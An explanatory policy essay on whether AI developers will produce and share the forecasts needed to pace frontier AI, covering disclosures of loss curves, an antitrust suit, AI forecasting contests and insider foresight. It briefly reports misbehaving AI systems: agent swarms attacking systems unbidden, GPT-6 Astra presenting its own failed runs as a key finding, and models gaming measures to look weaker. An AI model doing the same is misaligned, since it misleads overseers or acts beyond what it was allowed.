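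In the slowdown forecast, knowing whether China will sign is foreknowledge, because everyone will eventually see whether it does. Knowing whether a 90-day wait would prevent more harm than a 60-day one is closer to discovery. Developers could therefore spend too much on the first question and too little on the second.

### Where a developer's questions stop

A developer and a government often study the same subject for different purposes.

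| Subject | What a developer wants to know | What governments and the public need to know | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | When will the next models be ready, including rivals' models? | When will models become dangerous? | Large |
| Chip supply | How many chips can it get, and at what price? | Who will control most of the computing? | Large |
| Coming rules | Which rules will pass, and what will they cost? | Which rules would work best? | Moderate |
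| Jobs | Which employers will buy AI? | Who will lose work, and what would help them? | Small |
| Distribution of gains | How much can it charge? | Who will gain, and how could the gains be shared? | Small |
| Slowing down | Would a slowdown put it ahead or behind? | Would people be safer, and what would they give up? | Small |

Even where the overlap is large, the developer may stop its analysis too early. In the chip example, ordering is the better choice whenever the chance of a limit is below about 29 percent. Once the developer is confident that the chance is well above that, learning whether it is 40 or 60 percent would not change its order. But legislators deciding whether to rely on a treaty or write their own law might care a great deal about the difference.

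The data an AI developer collects for its own business show only part of AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic can see what its customers ask Claude to do, but not whether a worker who lost a job found another one. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for better data on AI-related job losses, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

A developer's view of a slowdown is also tied to its position in the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leading developer may honestly believe that a slowdown would be good for everyone and still choose to study questions that suit its position.

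### Pacing and the measurements it needs

Developers that want a slowdown have an unusually strong reason to share what they know. No developer can rely on an agreement to slow down without knowing how far the others have progressed, so the measurements each company makes for itself become more useful when rivals and governments can see them.

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to pace development. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He considered placing outside evaluators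 in each company, one of his three steps, the key to verifying any promise, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Amodei's November essay recommended laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. He also wrote that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public would improve society's oversight of the industry, even though the company he heads would have to pay for such analyses.

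On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. He acknowledged that publishing the numbers showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based partly on loss, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He also expected further transformative abilities once the loss reached roughly 0.68 to 0.70, although he did not know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

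Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that developers rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". Players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also tended to copy their opponents, except that here the copying helped the public.

These disclosures needed almost no extra computing, because both companies had already measured the loss for their own research. The race premium therefore hardly applied, and the main drawback was what rivals could learn. A member of METR's staff called OpenAI's recent data "amazingly valuable to the public" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

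A number that helps a company manage its own research may still make a poor limit for everybody. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 1,260. The one that splits the words into 1,400 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits them into 1,800 has 0.70. The second would seem to have reached Pachocki's threshold although it predicts no better. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per word on the same text, but they would have to agree on the text.

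Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Kaplan considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is hard to do safely, or to spend the time finding better training methods.

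Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They support a limit on loss but think other ways of pacing would work better.

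This is a general problem with relying on private foresight. A company that measures loss only to guide its own research has no reason to fool itself, but it gains a reason to distort the number in its favor if permission to train its next model depends on it. Outside evaluators could help catch false reporting by rerunning the measurement, but that would not solve the problem of a model designed to score badly.

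Governments can't easily do without the companies' figures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in models that anyone can use. Outsiders have even less information about models that only the developer can run.

### Whether rivals can legally share the work

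If the slowdown forecast cost $5 million and three developers each expected to gain $2 million from it, none would pay for it alone. If they split the bill, each would pay about $1.7 million and all three would gain. Joint funding could therefore produce analysis that no developer would fund alone, but competitors who cooperate have to consider antitrust law.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it.

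The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The employees had asked governments to support a global effort, and the plaintiffs say they accept that kind of appeal.

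Joint research is legally safer than a joint slowdown. Under a 1984 American law on cooperative research, courts weigh the benefits of a research venture against any harm to competition, and companies that notify the government don't face the usual triple damages. A shared study of whether China would comply with a treaty might well qualify. The risk is greater if the companies pool their training schedules to estimate how much a 90-day wait would hurt each of them, because they could use the same information to coordinate a slowdown. They could reduce the risk by sending the schedules to an independent group that published only the combined result.

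The suit could discourage even separate publication. If a court accepted same-day public statements of support as evidence of an agreement, a lawyer might worry about two chief scientists publishing matching charts within two weeks. Kaplan described the proposal as one that developers could use "individually", which is closer to what the plaintiffs accept and would be easier to defend than an agreement to respect a common limit.

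Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Huamani. Without an exemption, developers may find it easiest to pay outsiders for joint analysis, or to publish their own figures and let others combine them.

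### How much reaches the public, and how soon

The loss curves give a rough idea of the delay. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's charts begin with Claude 1 in 2023 and end with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The public therefore saw the November figure within about five weeks, the August figure after at least three months, and the Claude 1 figure after more than three years.

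Outsiders also get new tools later than developers do. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that one of Anthropic's internal models scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. At 13.6 points a year, that gap is about six months of progress, or less at the faster pace of late 2026. A government using the public model would have a good forecaster, but Anthropic would have a better one and would also know more about its own plans.

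Some of the information that comes out late matters to laws already in force. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that people often overestimated their training compute. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Legislators would have wanted to know that very capable models could fall below that threshold, but the law had been in force for 11 months when the company told the public.

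If a forecast loses half its value to legislators every three months, it keeps about 40 percent after four months and 6 percent after a year. Finnveden argued that AI companies, governments and opposition parties might need powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so that each could check what the others did with them. He also observed that people are more willing to support a new method before they learn that it contradicts them. A developer could take advantage of this by announcing a publication date before running the slowdown forecast.

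The remaining disagreement is mostly about what developers will do with analysis that they already have good reasons to produce. Optimists expect rivals to keep matching one another's disclosures, because pacing can't work without shared evidence. The disclosures so far are limited evidence for this, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported pacing when they released their curves, and the rapid progress the curves showed strengthened their argument. The evidence would be stronger if a developer that wanted an agreement found that it would probably collapse, and published the finding before governments signed.

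## Whether others can supply the analysis if developers do not

Developers' weak incentives matter much less if outsiders can do the analysis nearly as well. The public needs good forecasts, whoever pays for them. A developer that withholds an unwelcome forecast can't stop a foundation or a government ministry from paying to use the same model and asking it the same question.

Renting a frontier model is not expensive by the standards of a large foundation. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million it writes, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a simulation of treaty talks read 50 million tokens and wrote 10 million (both invented figures), it would cost $800. Running 500 simulations would then cost $400,000, plus the pay of the people who check them.

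### Access to the best models

Some AI safety researchers think outsiders don't need the support of a developer's leaders to do this analysis. Anyone can ask ChatGPT about a treaty, whether or not OpenAI's management cares about treaties. On this view, no developer is far ahead of the rest or keeps its best methods secret for long, so outsiders will have nearly the best models as long as one developer keeps selling access. Building a model and using it well also take different skills, so developers have a commercial reason to leave most uses to their customers.

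Others reply that developers have a lasting advantage in chips. Once AI systems can do most AI research, developers may use far more computing for that research than they sell, and outside projects could become uncompetitive. Developers might also stop selling their strongest models, because criminals could misuse them or because a model that can run a business is worth more to its owner than to a customer. Even a short wait for new models would matter more if progress sped up. Anthropic measured a trend of 13.6 points a year on its capability index. At that rate, a three-month wait leaves an outsider 3.4 points behind. If progress were four times as fast, the same wait would leave the outsider 13.6 points behind, which is a full year of progress at the measured rate.

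The sceptics' argument applies more strongly to safety research than to public analysis. Safety researchers have to keep up with the people making AI more powerful, so faster work outside the developers doesn't help if work inside them speeds up even more. A forecast about a treaty only has to be ready before governments decide, although they may have to decide sooner if AI speeds up everything else.

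Cotra discussed the same problem with 80,000 Hours from a funder's point of view. Open Philanthropy already paid for ChatGPT access for many of the people it supported, and she thought most of its money might eventually go to AI labour instead of salaries. But a developer with a large lead might keep its best system secret and sell one just good enough to beat its rivals' products.

A race could also drive up the price of access, but a funder can partly protect itself by owning shares in chip companies. If the price of computing tripled while the shares doubled, a fund holding cash could buy a third as much computing as before, and a fund holding the shares could buy two thirds. Cotra also suggested buying chips, renting them out in normal times and taking them back when needed. The funder would still need a developer's permission to run the latest model on the chips.

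Cotra herself expected companies to keep selling their models at least while AI systems were beginning to automate AI research. She thought the leading companies would then be within about a month of one another, so none could easily give up its customers. She was much less sure about later stages, because accelerating progress can turn a small lead into a large one. Her prediction looked right in late 2026, when Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development and Fable 5.2 was selling for considerably less than the model before it.

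Outside funders might still be too slow. Cotra said a proposal at Open Philanthropy usually started with a junior employee and could pass through up to four layers of approval. That process would be poorly suited to spending a billion dollars on AI labour in a few months.

### How good AI forecasting has become

Outsiders have had the most success with forecasting itself. The usual standard of comparison is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that the AI systems had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

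Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, is not convinced. Earlier in the year, its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collected objections from superforecasters. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so people and AI systems have answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where good data can make up for weak judgement. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one of them might beat the human score by luck. After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that AI models had not matched its forecasters in work for clients, though the sample was small. The company would lose business if clients believed that AI had matched its forecasters, but the objections to the test are reasonable.

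The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. When Metaculus ranked the professionals and AI systems individually, professionals took the top four places.

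A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the result worse overall. This fits the idea that one excellent forecast helps an official more than many mediocre ones.

The contests mostly test short-term forecasting. According to Metaculus, for example, all 297 scored questions in the spring tournament were about events that would be settled by May. A good score on such questions is only weak evidence that a bot can predict whether a government will still be complying with a treaty years later.

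According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen built most of the leading systems. They take a frontier model and add a scaffold, a program that guides the model's research and determines when it divides up the work. Alexander estimates that plain versions of ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which had 39 respondents, concluded that the choice of scaffold matters much more once everybody uses a frontier model.

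Metaculus offers $175,000 a year in prizes, according to its *FutureEval*, but the startups hope to earn far more from customers and trading. One founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Alexander. Traders' demand for accurate forecasts has therefore helped pay for tools that anyone can use on policy questions.

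Finnveden worried in 2024 that developers' early access to new models would leave outside forecasters unable to compete. So far, the outsiders have been ahead of the developers' public products. Anthropic's best internal model was about six months ahead of its best public one in late 2026, and a good scaffold seems to be worth about six months of model progress. If these two advantages are comparable, a startup using a public model with a scaffold could forecast about as well as a developer using its unreleased model without one. But the developer could build a scaffold too, and Alexander expects the large companies to copy the startups.

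### What an $8 forecast leaves out

Alexander tried FutureSearch's system by asking whether Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and estimated a 7 percent chance, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent.

At that price, few people would wait for someone else to pay. In the volunteer's dilemma with six parties, the chance that nobody supplies the good is 44 percent if it costs half of what each party would gain, but only about 1 in 4,000 if it costs a thousandth of that gain.

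Part of the slowdown forecast already exists. Alexander asked both systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1 percent and Preseen 2.2 percent. Alexander's political allies were investing heavily in such a treaty. He decided the question was probably too unusual for the systems to answer well, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views.

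It would be hard to prove him wrong. An estimate of 1 percent implies that one of 100 similar treaties would happen, and an estimate of 2.2 percent implies that about two would, but there will never be 100 similar treaties to check. The difference still matters, because a foundation deciding whether to campaign for the treaty would have more than twice as much reason to do so at the higher estimate.

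A single probability also gives officials little help in deciding what to do. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change its chances. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI could make this kind of analysis affordable, since it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. It read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

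AI systems are weaker at forecasting the effects of a particular choice. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems were probably improving gradually but were still worse than top superforecasters.

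Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, as prediction markets can, because governments may choose long waits only when they are already alarmed. An AI system could reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team, but at $8 each the forecasts would cost about $8,200. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to find out whether AI systems can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

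### Research that nobody can easily grade

Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements in the first round. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

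An official who read only the conclusions of such a study could easily have believed them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November, including newer ones, and none met its standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although they scored about the same on Epoch AI's general capability index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a funder can't simply have one copy of a model check another. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

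Outside groups need experts as well as a model, but so do developers. Developers can pay more and have more people who understand how AI is built. But a university is probably a better place to find someone who can judge whether an analysis of Chinese politics makes sense.

According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), the main obstacle to better forecasting and research tools in 2024 was weak models. By 2026 it was often that nobody had put in the work to build the tools. The paper suggests that as AI does more of that work, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools quickly. The remaining difficulties would be paying for the computing, getting people to trust the right tools, and finding "ground truth", a way to tell whether an answer is correct.

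Forecasts can be checked against events, and Forethought thinks that appetite for investment in forecasting "probably already exists". The outlook is worse for conceptual research, such as working out what would make a slowdown fair to countries that are behind. Forethought worries mainly that readers have trouble telling a correct explanation from a merely satisfying one, and that a system trained to please them may learn to persuade them instead of finding the truth. Investors may well be less interested too, since a startup can't show them a track record. But more money, whether from a charity or a developer, would not solve the main problem.

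Forethought proposes that organisations with less money but better incentives test the tools that richer companies build and publish the results. Testing tools costs less than building them, and ForecastBench and Metaculus already publish such tests for forecasting.

### Whether insiders see AI progress more clearly

Outsiders have done worse at forecasting AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of progress with predictions from his own writing, surveys of researchers, published scenarios and LEAP. LEAP is a three-year panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*).

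Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 or soon after, he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected models to be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion in July.

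The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters still gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one that year. Anyone who relies on AI forecasters to predict AI progress may therefore repeat the human forecasters' mistake.

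According to Todd, company leaders came closer but were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

There are exceptions to this pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected a score near 90 percent on one coding test in 2025, but progress stopped at around 80. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, marks well-known predictions for 2025 by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as missed, though it selects the most publicized predictions and is strict about dates. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's. This happened later than he predicted,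 and only at companies like his own, but he was closer than someone who had dismissed the idea.

Company leaders might have done better because they had seen unreleased models, and someone who has tested the next model has little need to forecast its scores. But this advantage should be greatest over the next few months, and a six-month prediction that takes up to 18 months to come true is not especially accurate.

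People without such access did well too. Todd cites an estimate that AI had progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. That made the scenario one of the most accurate predictions. Its lead writer had left OpenAI in 2024. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google long before, was one of the few people who foresaw the mathematical breakthrough. Todd largely blames his early errors on how he read public data. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had stopped doing this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

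An optimist with no inside information will also look well informed whenever progress is fast. Suppose company leaders always predict progress at twice the old rate, while superforecasters always predict the old rate. The leaders will be more accurate if progress doubles and less accurate if it doesn't change, even if neither group has inside information. Todd's many examples don't settle whether the leaders know more, because the examples are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will probably all be too low. Company leaders also have a reason to sound optimistic, since it attracts investors.

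Optimism and a correct reading of the public trend therefore seem to explain more of the leaders' success than inside information, though the evidence is thin. A better test would ask the same questions of two groups of employees at a developer, those who have used its unreleased models and those who have not, and score both groups over several years. If inside information matters little, outsiders can correct much of their error by taking recent trends more seriously.

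### Which questions still need a developer

The slowdown forecast contains some questions that outsiders can answer well and others for which they lack the data.

| Question | What outsiders can do with public models | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Will each government sign? | Produce cheap forecasts and update them daily | Governments' private positions |
| Will each still comply after a year? | Study past treaties and make conditional forecasts, which are less reliable | Intelligence reports |
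| How much ground would developers outside the agreement gain? | Estimate it from chip supplies and released models | Training costs and the abilities of unreleased models |
| Is a 90-day wait better than a 60-day one? | Set out the reasoning and test different assumptions | Data on how much a new model speeds up research, and on how long its faults take to find |
| Which terms matter most? | Run simulations and have experts judge them | A reliable way to check the answer |

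Developers know little more than a good think tank about whether China will sign an agreement. A government's own intelligence agencies would probably be more useful than an AI company for assessing compliance.

Outsiders could not work out how long the wait should be just by renting computing power, however, because its benefit depends on what happens inside a developer in the first weeks after training, when outsiders may not know that the model exists. If a new model doubles the speed of research and testers usually need 80 days to find its worst faults, a 60-day wait would end too early. If the model speeds up research by only 5 percent and testers need ten days, 60 days may be too long. Outsiders have been wrong about simpler facts, such as the amount of computing used to train Claude models, which they overestimated until Anthropic corrected them.

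A developer could fill much of this gap without making a forecast. It could publish how much each new model sped up its research over the first 90 days and when its testers found each serious fault. A startup or university could then work out what delays of different lengths would achieve. Readers would not have to trust the developer's conclusions, though they would still need auditors to check its numbers.
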